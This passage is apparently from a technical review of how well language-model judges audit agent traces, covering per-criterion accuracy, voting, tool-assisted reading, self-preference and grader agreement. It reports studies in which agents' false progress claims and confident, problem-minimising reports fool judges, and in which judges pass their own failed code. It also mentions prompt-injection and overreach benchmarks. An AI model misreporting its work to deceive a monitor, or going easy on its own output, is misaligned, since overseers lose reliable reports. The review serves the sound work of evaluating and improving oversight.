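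The models differ much more on traces than on reports. Without Llama 3.1 8B, which was close to guessing on reports, the scores span 9 points on reports and almost 19 on traces. Qwen3.5 27B scores 16 points lower on traces than on reports, while GPT-5.4 scores only two points lower. The length of the traces is one likely reason, but a coding trace also contains failed attempts and repairs that a finished report does not.

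A judge is less likely to get a whole rubric right than any single criterion. If it is right 89.4% of the time on each criterion and its errors are independent, it would get all eight relay criteria right in about 41% of traces. If code checked five of them and the judge read only the other three, it would get those three right in about 71%. A relay trace is probably much shorter than 49,400 tokens, so the real figures may be higher, but using code would still improve accuracy.

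### How much to ask in one call

An auditor can check every criterion in one call, or read the trace again for each. Peng and colleagues compared the two on a fixed fifth of the benchmark with six models, none of them among the top three on coding traces. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy on coding traces for four of the six, compared with one criterion per call:

| Judge | 2 criteria | 3 criteria | 4 criteria | 5 criteria |
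|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −1.9 | −11.5 | −15.7 | −25.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 | −19.7 |

With four or five criteria in a call, all six models lost accuracy, often by ten points or more. On research reports the worst loss was 6.5 points, and some scores rose slightly. The sizes of these changes are rough, because a fifth of the coding half is only about 170 criteria, of which perhaps 30 are failures. That may be why Kimi lost less with five criteria than with four. The direction is clear enough to justify separate calls for a long trace, although eight calls on an average coding trace would send the model almost 400,000 tokens. For a short relay trace, separate calls would add very few tokens.

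A related design gives each judge one kind of problem to look for. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* on 59 traces of a research agent in which experts had marked 281 errors. They used six specialised judges, all Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model. The judges separately checked the plan, departures from it, the choice of tools, individual tool calls, logical consistency and wasted effort. Together they caught 267 of the errors and correctly located 241, or 86% of all the errors. The single general judge supplied with the dataset caught 154 and located 138, or 49%.

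Six judges have more chances than one to mention any given error, so part of this gap may come from flagging more. The judge of tool calls was correct in 88% of its flags, the judge of departures from the plan in 51%, and the judge of plan quality in 37%. Jia and colleagues don't report this figure for the general judge, so we can't tell how much of the gain would remain if the false alarm rates were equal. They had also refined the specialised prompts on other traces from the same dataset and included worked examples.

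When the general judge's prompt described how the agent system worked, the judge located 138 errors, up from 87, although it caught almost the same number as before (154 against 151). An auditor of Spell programs might benefit in the same way from a description of the language.

### Strict wording and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues also tried two additions to the standard prompt. In the strict version, they told the judge to pass a criterion only if the trace met it explicitly and completely, and to fail anything implicit or ambiguous. On coding traces, this raised the scores of Qwen3.5 27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered those of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2 and GLM-5.1 by 4.6. In the flexible version, they told the judge to accept equivalent wording, which lowered the scores of five of the six models.

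Peng and colleagues attribute this to weaker models being more sensitive to how a prompt is phrased. Another possible explanation is that the weaker models had been passing too much. A strict prompt would then correct them but make an already careful judge reject good work. A strict prompt is therefore worth testing on labelled traces with the chosen auditor, and a setting that suits one model may not suit its successor.

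Repeated votes have a more predictable effect. Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict on a criterion with probability *p* each time, and an odd number *k* of independent calls decide by majority. The chance that the majority is right is

```
P(correct) = sum, for j from (k + 1)/2 to k, of  C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)
```

where *C(k, j)* is the number of ways to choose *j* calls out of *k*. If *p* is 0.8, three votes raise the chance to 0.90 and five to 0.94. If *p* is 0.4, three votes lower it to 0.35 and five to 0.32. Voting corrects a judge that is usually right about a criterion and happens to slip, and it makes things worse where the judge is usually wrong.

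The results follow this closely. On coding traces, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 3.3 points from three votes, 4.3 from five and 4.0 from nine, and most other models also gained little beyond three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. It usually gave the wrong verdict on about a fifth of the criteria, and the majority of nine votes was wrong on all of those. In Mohammadi's test, three votes took about three times as long as one and brought no measurable gain. All three votes missed 32 of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed.

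### Finding the evidence before judging it

An auditor can also search a long trace for the relevant passages before judging them. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), for example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 receive the trace as a file and explore it with ordinary command-line tools. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) puts the trace in a container that the judge can inspect, along with the task instruction, the agent's written guidance and its final files.

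*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) measured whether this helps on recordings of computer work with a median of 121 steps. People recorded themselves doing pairs of nearly identical tasks. A recording counts as a pass when matched with its own instruction, and as a fail when matched with the instruction for the other task in the pair, even though the work looks finished. In one such fail, the instruction asks for a triangle in a logo, but the person draws a pentagon, recolours it and exports it successfully. Some judges received the whole recording in one prompt, while others were coding agents that could open screenshots and search the log.

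| Judge | Method | True passes recognised | True fails recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One pass | 56.4 | 80.7 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 71.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | One pass | 93.8 | 61.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 75.3 | 65.4 | 70.4 |

Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12 points and lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's by seven. The comparison changes the whole software setup around the model, so it doesn't show that the searching itself made the difference. These 528 cases were also selected for difficulty. Three other models each judged every case eight times, and a case counted as hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. On the 683 easier cases, GPT-5.5 with tools scored 92.6 and Qwen in one pass scored 96.0.

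GPT-5.5 was also O'Connor's auditor for the first set of games. With tools, it rejected 28% of good recordings and accepted 10% of bad ones in this test. If its error rates were similar on Spell traces, which nobody has tested, it would be more likely to fail a sound program than to pass a broken one. This is only a hint, because computer recordings and Lisp programs have little in common.

Chen and colleagues used their failed runs to compare more ways of reading a trace. All the auditors in this comparison also had the correct answer to the agent's task.

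| Way of reading | Decisive step found |
|---|---|
| The whole trace in one pass | 28.1% |
| Choose the half with the failure, then halve again | 12.9% |
| One step at a time, from the start | 16.7% |
| Search the trace with tools | 30.3% |
| Search, then rerun the system from the suspected step | 33.3% |

Halving probably does so badly because one wrong choice permanently rules out the right answer. An earlier paper, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), found that reading step by step was better for locating the failing step than reading in one pass, and attributed this to models losing details in long texts. The two results come from different models and different records, so the best way of reading has to be checked again when the model or the records change.

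A model that reads the whole trace at once can also mistake an error's consequences for separate errors. *RecordRoute* (2026) describes an agent that repeats another agent's false claim, so that the error seems to occur at two steps. The paper's trained method first picks out the faulty record, then uses it to decide what went wrong. If the third relay changes "five" to "six", all the later wordings will contain "six" too. An auditor should compare each relay's reply with the message it received, or it may also blame the relays that passed the mistake on accurately.

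### What a stronger auditor adds

A model can be better at the task than the agent, which is the usual reason for choosing a stronger model as auditor, and still be unable to read the trace accurately. A weaker model may be good enough if the trace is short and the criterion is simple. Mohammadi's 14B judge caught every planted fault that left the reply unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same task, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all the clean ones. Small models also did well in the earlier experiments with temporal rules, when a formal checker handled the reasoning about order.

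Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, provides some of the best evidence on newer judges. Three models judged patches that 35 coding agents had written for 250 faults in public software. The judges saw the name of the project, the description of the fault and the patch, and the projects' tests supplied the reference label. The figures are medians over the 35 agents:

| Judge | False passes, as a share of failed patches | False fails, as a share of good patches |
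|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

GPT-6 Sol let through far fewer bad patches but also rejected more good ones, so its apparently better judgement is partly greater strictness. Averaging its success rates on good and bad patches gives roughly 69%, against about 60% and 62% for the other two. That is an improvement, but GPT-6 Sol still passed 40% of failed patches, which makes it a poor auditor. None of the three could run the code or look at the rest of the project.

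On the same faults, all three judges also accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The association was strongest for GPT-6 Sol, although it is newer than the GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 behind some of the agents. Better agents presumably fail in less obvious ways. Li's data are observational and can't show that this is the cause, but the same pattern appeared with eight configurations of another agent system on the same faults. An auditor tested on traces from last year's agents could therefore perform worse on this year's.

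#### Is checking easier than doing?

Arguments for using models as auditors often assume that checking work is easier than doing it. This is plausible for the relay. GPT-5.4 had to plan the chain and write it as a Spell program, while an auditor can check one of the criteria just by comparing each message with the reply before it.

Clear rules of this kind seem to suit model judges. *ScopeBench* (2026) uses a judge to look for actions that go beyond what the user authorised. An expert relabelled 100 of its traces and found 36 violations. The judge had caught all 36 but had also raised 14 false alarms. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with people on 95.7% of criteria for phone-operating agents, with a kappa of 0.89. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reached a kappa of 0.85 with experts when scoring single turns, but the sample was only 50 turns, and a single turn is much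 shorter than a trace.

The advantage shrinks when the evidence is spread out or the auditor has to notice something nobody described. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), model judges reviewing recorded runs of web agents had F1 scores of 84% to 90% on needless repetition but only 27% to 34% on unwanted side effects. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, while recognising a side effect requires knowing what the agent should have left alone. The judges also had no screenshots, and side effects were rare in these runs (19 in 292), which makes a high F1 harder to reach.

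Li's patches are harder to reconcile with the argument that checking work is easier than redoing it. Judges accepted failed patches far more often on faults that few other agents had fixed. As the share of other agents that fixed the fault rose from none to all, the false-pass rate fell by 38 to 48 points, depending on the judge. So the patches that were hardest to write correctly also tended to be the hardest to check, at least from the patch alone. Checking would be much easier for an auditor that could run the tests, and it might well then be easier than redoing the work.

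#### Gaps in the record

A stronger model doesn't help much if the trace lacks the evidence. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the decisive mistake in each of 126 failed multi-agent runs. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the 11 models in the main comparison, at 45%. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45% and 50% over repeated trials. Random guessing would be right about 12% of the time.

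The judges saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, and the benchmark behind these runs records what the agents wrote but not the prompts they received. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 failures in that benchmark and concluded that a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of them from such a log. The reference labels are also a limitation. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 was not consistently better than the much older GPT-4o at locating failures in the same benchmark. People had generally labeled the first mistake, while GPT-5.1's answer was often a later step in the same chain of events, such as the point where an agent should have caught the error. That answer is scored as wrong but may be just as useful to a developer.

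None of these tests measures the added difficulty of auditing a program in an unfamiliar language like Spell. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a month before O'Connor posted the paper, so the model could have seen little, if any, Spell code in training. The audited agent received error messages when it got the language wrong, but an auditor that misunderstands what `!extend` passes on gets none. Without the audit prompt, readers can't tell whether GPT-5.5 was given a description of the language.

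Pairs of programs like Mohammadi's could measure this directly. Somebody could make one change to each of a few correct relay programs, such as sending the opening sentence to every relay or replacing one fresh call with `!extend`, and run both versions. An auditor that understands Spell would fail the altered program and pass the original, whereas failing both would show only that the auditor is strict.

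## Systematic errors of model graders

Repeated votes remove some of the noise from an auditor's random mistakes, but they don't remove a bias, which pushes every vote in the same direction. A bias can also make one agent look better than another when both work equally well. Peng and colleagues read the incorrect verdicts of leading models on RuVerBench and found two main types of error with opposite effects. Some judges over-credited a trace by treating a fragment of the evidence as the whole, while others over-demanded, failing a trace for something the rubric did not require.

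### Over-crediting

One RuVerBench criterion required a coding agent to read a file before editing it. The agent created a file and then edited it without reading it. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the trace because it treated the new file as already known, a sensible exception that the criterion does not include. Another criterion required the agent to merge similar tests into one test that runs on several inputs. GPT-5.4 found some merged tests and passed the trace, although other tests still repeated each other.

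Suppose the program in the relay passes on the latest wording at every step except the sixth, where it sends the opening sentence again. The trace should fail, because the message in every prompt must match the previous reply. An auditor that sees three correct handovers and assumes the rest are correct will pass it. Stopping too early is an easy mistake because each correct handover looks like the evidence that the criterion describes.

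*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a judge's false passes depend on the way it reads a run. The benchmark has 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, and GPT-5.4 Mini judges the runs. People also marked 1,094 criteria as met or unmet across 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. The judge either read each run as a whole or looked at every step separately, counting a criterion as met if any single step seemed to show it. It passed 79 of the criteria that people had failed when it read whole runs, and 188 when it judged step by step. People had failed about a third of the criteria, so judging step by step raised the false-pass rate from roughly 22% to 52%.

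Much of the difference probably comes from the rule for combining the steps, which counts a criterion as met once any step appears to meet it, even if the agent later undoes that work. An auditor that reads a relay trace in pieces should require all eight handovers to be correct, not just one.

Over-crediting can be tested by taking a trace in which every relay is correct and breaking one relay at a time. An auditor that notices the break at the second relay but misses it at the seventh is not checking them all. A plausible remedy is to make the auditor fill in a row for each relay, with the message sent and the reply that preceded it, before giving a verdict. RuVerBench's guideline for human annotators contains another useful rule, that a plan to do something does not show that the agent did it.

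Adding examples to the prompt may do more harm than good. Quinn and colleagues gave their small judge four labelled traces along with the general-purpose rubric, and its false passes rose from 9 to 17 of 52 failed runs. The RuVerBench tests showed that strict wording helps some judges and hurts others.

### Over-demanding

In one RuVerBench case, a research report described the filters GitHub uses to catch matches with public code. The report met the criterion, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not explicitly calling them a necessary safeguard. On coding traces, GPT-5.4 often treated an optional step as a requirement, or enforced a conditional rule when its condition had never been met. An auditor would make the same mistake if it rejected a relay program for having no way to handle failed calls when every call had succeeded.

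One likely mechanism is that the judge applies a general standard of good work instead of the written criterion, which can also make it too lenient. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a trace with English output because the user had written in English, although the criterion required Chinese.

Jang and colleagues had five other models rescore the 128 iPhone runs. The table gives each judge's kappa with people on whether a run succeeded:

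| Judge | Kappa | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (the benchmark's judge) | 0.77 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20.3% |

GPT-5.4 wrongly passed one run and wrongly failed 27. These counts imply that people passed 52 runs, so GPT-5.4 rejected just over half of those. (One table in the paper gives a human pass rate equivalent to 45 runs, which doesn't fit the other counts.) Yet GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of 18 models on RuVerBench's coding traces. The tasks differ, since the iPhone judge works from screenshots and decides whether the agent "fully and completely" achieved the goal, a phrase that a strict judge may take very literally.

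One can test whether an auditor is too demanding by giving it traces that are unusual but correct, such as a relay written as a recursive function or one that repeats a failed call. It also helps to make the auditor quote the part of the criterion that the trace breaks, and to send the case to a person if it can't. Telling judges to be flexible is not a dependable remedy, since it mostly lowered their accuracy on RuVerBench's coding traces. The choice of judge made a large difference in iOSWorld, where GPT-5.4 had 27 false fails and 1 false pass, while GPT-5.4 Mini had 8 false fails and 6 false passes.

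### Preference for a model's own work

A judge shows self-preference if it overrates its own output more than it overrates other models' output. Family preference is the same bias towards models from the same developer. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng gave an influential account of self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that the 2024 study found that models better at recognising their own writing also preferred it more strongly. A rival explanation is familiarity, meaning that judges favour text they find easy to predict.

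Early measurements of self-preference had a serious flaw, because a strong model often writes better answers and may be right to score its own higher. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own answer with a separate "gold" judgement of the same answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known correct answers and found that much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified. The harmful part, a judge's preference for its own wrong answers, was most persistent on questions that the judge answered badly. Chae and colleagues report that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing the answers at all.

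#### Yes-or-no criteria

Most of this work concerns scores or choices between two answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied verdicts on single criteria, which is much closer to a trace audit. Twelve models produced outputs and judged one another's. Code could check every criterion, so the correct verdicts were known. Some criteria came from IFEval, a set of exact writing instructions such as "no commas", and others were the hidden tests of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The researchers then calculated, for each judge:

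```
self-preference ratio = (false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs)
                        / (average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs)
```

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a judge that is equally lenient with everyone also scores 1. These are the ratios for five of the judges, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Judge | Writing instructions | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
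| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |

GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as other models' failed code. It was the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it presumably passed very little of the other models' failed code, and dividing by a small rate gives a large ratio. Its own mistakes might also have been harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how often the judges had assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and fell to zero only in the easiest.

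GPT-5 may have favoured its own code without recognising it. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it the same way when judging the program, and will then pass its own mistake whoever it thinks the author is. Grouping by the average accuracy of 12 judges can't rule this out, because the misreading may be peculiar to GPT-5. This explanation fits well with the finding that harmful self-preference is most persistent where the judge does badly at the task itself.

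The two explanations need different remedies. Hiding the author might stop favouritism, but it would not correct a misunderstanding that the judge and author share. A judge from another model family can help with both, if it does not share the misunderstanding. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families by majority vote on the writing instructions. The committee was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, but some remained. The quality of the members mattered more than the diversity of their families.

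They also analysed medical conversations, for which a committee's verdicts had to serve as the ground truth. Criteria that penalise an answer for something it contains were more prone to self-preference in these conversations than criteria that reward an answer. The relay rubric has two prohibitions of roughly this kind, which is another reason to use code to search for violations first.

#### Evidence from agents' runs

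Studies of agents have produced very different estimates of how much model graders favour their own model family. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored the same conversations between agents and simulated users on a 7-point scale. Opus gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for the others. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored agents that handled customer complaints, and each favoured its own family most.

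*INFUSE* (2026) found a smaller self-preference effect in 2,996 runs testing whether agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Compared with two judges from other families, GPT-4o-mini, an old model, was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards GPT agents than towards the rest. All three judges marked slightly under 20% of the runs as compromised. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), two families of judges graded each other's written answers against a rubric, and the tiny difference between them was in the direction opposite to self-preference.

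A difference between two judges doesn't show which is wrong. In GAUGE, Opus may have been too generous to Claude agents, GPT-5.5 may have been too harsh, or one judge may have detected a real strength that the other missed. Only a reference label can distinguish these possibilities.

iOSWorld's own judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, comes from the same developer as two of the agents it scored. Jang and colleagues had a Gemini model rescore about 510 runs by those agents. If GPT-5.4 Mini had favoured its relatives, the outside judge should have passed fewer of their runs. It passed more in all four groups, by an average of 3 points.

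The figures for the Opus runs suggest that the Gemini judge was not simply more lenient in general, since Gemini 3 Flash passed 3.9 points fewer of those runs than GPT-5.4 Mini did. GPT-5.4 Mini was therefore stricter than Gemini 3 Flash on runs from its own model family, despite being more lenient on a competitor's. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 39 of its own runs, where people had passed 52, so it did not inflate its total either. This is good evidence against a large family preference in these judges, though not against one in GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

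### GPT-5.6 Sol as judge of its own programs

In O'Connor's concurrent games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24 of its own runs and 24 of GPT-5.4's. Counting full and partial credit, it passed 22 of its own and 9 of GPT-5.4's. O'Connor has neither reference labels nor a second judge's verdicts for these runs, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol wrote better programs or judged its own more favourably. Both models are also from OpenAI. If the judge favours OpenAI models in general, that could raise both totals, and the gap would reflect only any additional favour it showed its own runs.

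If bias explained the whole gap, the two models would really have succeeded equally often. In that case, assuming the judge never failed a good run, it would have had to pass 87% to 92% of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad runs but no more than 38% of GPT-5.4's to produce totals of 22 and 9. That is hard to believe, since most of its verdicts on its own failures would have to be wrong. Some of the lead is therefore probably real, although bias could have exaggerated it.

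The lead in full credit, 9 runs to 3, is much less secure. By the same calculation, judge error could explain the whole lead if the judge gave full credit to only 29% to 38% of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs that did not deserve it, compared with 0% to 12.5% for GPT-5.4. At the upper end of these ranges, a threefold difference would be enough, and GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B both showed larger differences on programming problems. Full credit also depends on finer judgements, such as whether a misaddressed message counts as an error.

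None of this shows whether GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself, judged fairly or was too hard on its own runs, as Opus was on the iPhone tasks. There are only 48 traces, so O'Connor could have a judge from another developer score them all again, and code could check the bidders' names and the origin of each bid.

### The agent's own account

Many traces include the agent's explanation of what it is doing. In a Spell trace, this might be a comment in the code, a variable name or a sentence in the final report. An auditor that believes the explanation without checking it against the calls will pass failures that the agent describes as successes.

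*Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolated the effect of an agent's stated reasoning on judges' verdicts in 800 runs by web agents. The researchers rewrote only the reasoning and left every action and screenshot unchanged, so any systematic change in the verdicts came from the rewriting. They tested nine judges, mostly from 2024 and 2025. For GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, false claims of progress raised the false-pass rate by 20 to 30 points. A more confident tone with no new claims had a smaller effect, about 5 to 10 points. In one run, the agent selected the wrong date for a hotel booking. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the original trace but passed the version where the agent said it had chosen the right date.

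False claims raised GPT-4o's false-pass rate by 27.3 points when it judged from screenshots and by 17.5 points when it judged from written descriptions instead, so poor reading of screenshots was only part of the problem. A judge's accuracy on ordinary traces did not predict how well it would resist false claims.

The effect also appeared without any rewriting afterwards. Two agents built on the same model attempted 50 tasks. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and play problems down. Both completed nearly the same number of tasks, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 percentage points.

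Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of false progress claims from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Hiding the reasoning removed the effect, but the judges then recognised fewer genuine successes, by up to about 13 points for o4-mini. The researchers suggest that judges need the reasoning to interpret the actions. In general, remedies that reduced false passes also increased false fails, so the judges may have become stricter without becoming better at telling success from failure.

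Hiding the agent's account should hinder the auditor less in a relay audit. A click on a web page can be hard to interpret without knowing its purpose, whereas a self-call in Spell comes with its function and full prompt. The account is still useful, especially when it counts against the agent. If the agent admits in a comment that it wrote the last two wordings itself to save time, the auditor should check those wordings. A sensible rule is that the auditor can use the account to look for faults but should never give a pass based on the account alone.

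The auditor can first give a verdict without seeing the program's comments, then read them and change the verdict only if it can cite a call that justifies the change. To test whether an auditor needs this procedure, evaluators can add comments claiming success to failed relay traces, leave the code and calls unchanged, and count how many verdicts change.

### Length, style and order

Much of the older evidence on these effects comes from judges that choose between two answers and may favor the longer one or the one shown first. An auditor that evaluates a single trace doesn't make this comparison, so those results may not apply.

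The limited evidence on single verdicts doesn't suggest that judges favour longer work. Quinn and colleagues divided their failed customer-service traces into three groups by length. With the general-purpose rubric, the judge passed 5 of the 18 failures in the shortest group and none of the 17 in the longest. Long failures may contain more visible signs of trouble, such as repeated errors. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, longer written answers got no advantage when judges graded them against a rubric. An auditor can test for a length effect by adding harmless material, such as extra file listings, to labelled traces and checking whether the verdicts change.

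Quinn and colleagues' figures give little support for their claim that fluent, confident traces fool judges most. On the harder airline tasks, the judge with the general-purpose rubric passed three of eight failures by the more fluent agent and four of eight by the plainer one. The new rubric corrected two of these errors for the more fluent agent and one for the plainer one, which is better evidence about the rubric than about fluency. The controlled rewriting in *Gaming the Judge* is better evidence that style matters, though style had less effect in that study than false claims did.

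The order of criteria could still affect an audit if the auditor receives several at once, because its answer to one may influence the next. Running the list again in reverse would reveal this. Using a separate call for each criterion avoids the problem, although Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference on the writing instructions when judges saw one criterion at a time. For long traces, that slight increase matters much less than the large losses of accuracy RuVerBench recorded with several criteria per call.

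### Hiding the author and the hoped-for result

A blinded auditor doesn't know which model produced a trace. Chae and colleagues provide the best evidence that blinding matters. They had ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then score one another's sets on a 7-point scale. Since every model chose from the same sentences, the judges could not recognise a model by its writing style.

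Without labels, GPT-5.5 scored its own sets 0.86 points higher than the others. But most judges gave higher scores to the sets from certain models. Average self-preference was close to zero after adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge. This analysis excluded two judges that used two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. A different analysis of all ten judges also found no significant average self-preference, but the judges varied considerably, so an individual model could still favour its own sets.

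The researchers then told the judges that a set was either "your own selection" or another model's, whether or not this was true. The same sets scored 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, and all ten judges showed this difference. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores by 0.34 points for sets labelled as another model's but did not raise them for sets labelled as its own. In a second test, with research proposals, the label changed the overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale and lowered the feasibility score.

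Neither task had correct answers, and a label should influence a grader less when it judges whether two pieces of text match than when it judges whether a story is original. But labels are easy to remove. Whoever prepares the audit can replace model names in the trace, the file names and the usage records with random codes. Some clues will remain. About half the time, a simple statistical classifier correctly identified which of the ten models had chosen a set, compared with 10% by chance. The sets contained none of the models' own prose, so a program surely reveals more about which model wrote it than a set reveals about which model chose it.

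An auditor can measure how model names affect its verdicts by judging each trace twice, once with the model's real name and once with another. If the verdicts change more often than they do when a trace is judged twice with the same name, the name has influenced them.

The auditor shouldn't know the hoped-for result either. If the audit prompt describes the study as a test of whether the newer model orchestrates better, the auditor may be more likely to find that it does. The auditor also shouldn't be told that a run returned a plausible report or passed its outcome test, since it is supposed to judge the procedure separately. For the same reason, medical researchers blind the people who assess patients. Chae and colleagues tested the effect of author labels, not expected results, so their experiment doesn't show how large this effect would be.

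### A decisive test for self-preference

The most direct test for self-preference compares a judge's false-pass rate on its own traces with its rate on other models' traces, using human reference labels. It applies the ratio that Pombal and colleagues calculated to criteria that code can't check. The labelers should not know which model wrote each trace.

Even with correct labels, one judge's ratio is not enough to show that the judge favors its own work. If GPT-5.6 Sol passed more of its own failures than GPT-5.4's, its failures might be harder to detect, as those of stronger agents seemed to be in Li's study of software patches. A second judge from an unrelated model family should therefore grade the same traces.

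Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol passes 30% of its own failed traces and 10% of GPT-5.4's, a ratio of 3. If the outside judge passes 15% and 10% of the same traces, its ratio is 1.5, which reflects how much harder the first group is to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol's ratio is twice that, and the difference is evidence of self-preference. If the outside judge also passes 30% and 10%, the ratios match and there is no evidence of self-preference.

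*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) made a similar correction to scores for written answers. For each question, the researchers subtracted a person's relative scores for three models' answers from the judge's, then subtracted any deviation that judges outside the family shared. The remaining family preference was at most 0.035 standard deviations in either direction, no more than chance would produce.

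The test needs about 80 failed traces from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-pass rates of 20% and 40% at the 5% significance level. By its own count, GPT-5.6 Sol failed only two of its 24 concurrent games. Planting faults in working programs would easily supply the rest, but would only show whether the judge goes easier on code that looks like its own. Some of the failures have to be natural to show whether the judge shares the misunderstandings that lead its own model to write faulty programs.

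## Disagreement between graders

O'Connor used one auditor for each set of games. A second grader reading the same traces would almost certainly have disagreed with some of the verdicts, and each disagreement would have pointed to a mistake or an ambiguous criterion. Counting disagreements is one of the easiest checks on an audit because it needs no reference labels. But a low count can mislead, because two graders can often agree without having read the traces well.

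### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of traces on which two graders give the same verdict. Two graders who hand out verdicts at random will also agree on some traces, and Cohen's kappa subtracts that amount:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept its usual proportion of passes but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

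Elkoussy and Perez provide a good example. They compared their rule about tool outputs, which calls an answer grounded if its details all appear there, with a model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which read the whole trace and decided whether it supported every factual claim in the answer. The rule called 20.9% of answers grounded and the judge 6.4%, and they agreed on 77.6%, which sounds respectable. But both usually say "not grounded", so they would agree often in any case:

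```
chance agreement = 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 0.754
kappa = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.09
```

These three percentages also determine how often each combination of verdicts occurred:

| | Judge: grounded | Judge: not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: grounded | 2.5% | 18.4% |
| Rule: not grounded | 3.9% | 75.2% |

Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low kappa to the imbalance between the two verdicts, and conclude that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. The table contradicts that conclusion, because about 60% of the answers that the judge called grounded break the rule. If the judge treated the rule as necessary, all of those answers would satisfy it, and the judge and the rule would agree on 85.5% of answers. The rule and the judge seem to measure different things. For example, refusals satisfy the rule, and a judge may accept a file path that the agent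 pieced together from two outputs.

### When nearly every trace passes

Suppose two people grade 100 relay traces and disagree on eight. Kappa depends heavily on how many traces they pass:

| | Each passes 95 | Each passes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 91 | 46 |
| Both fail | 1 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |
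| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

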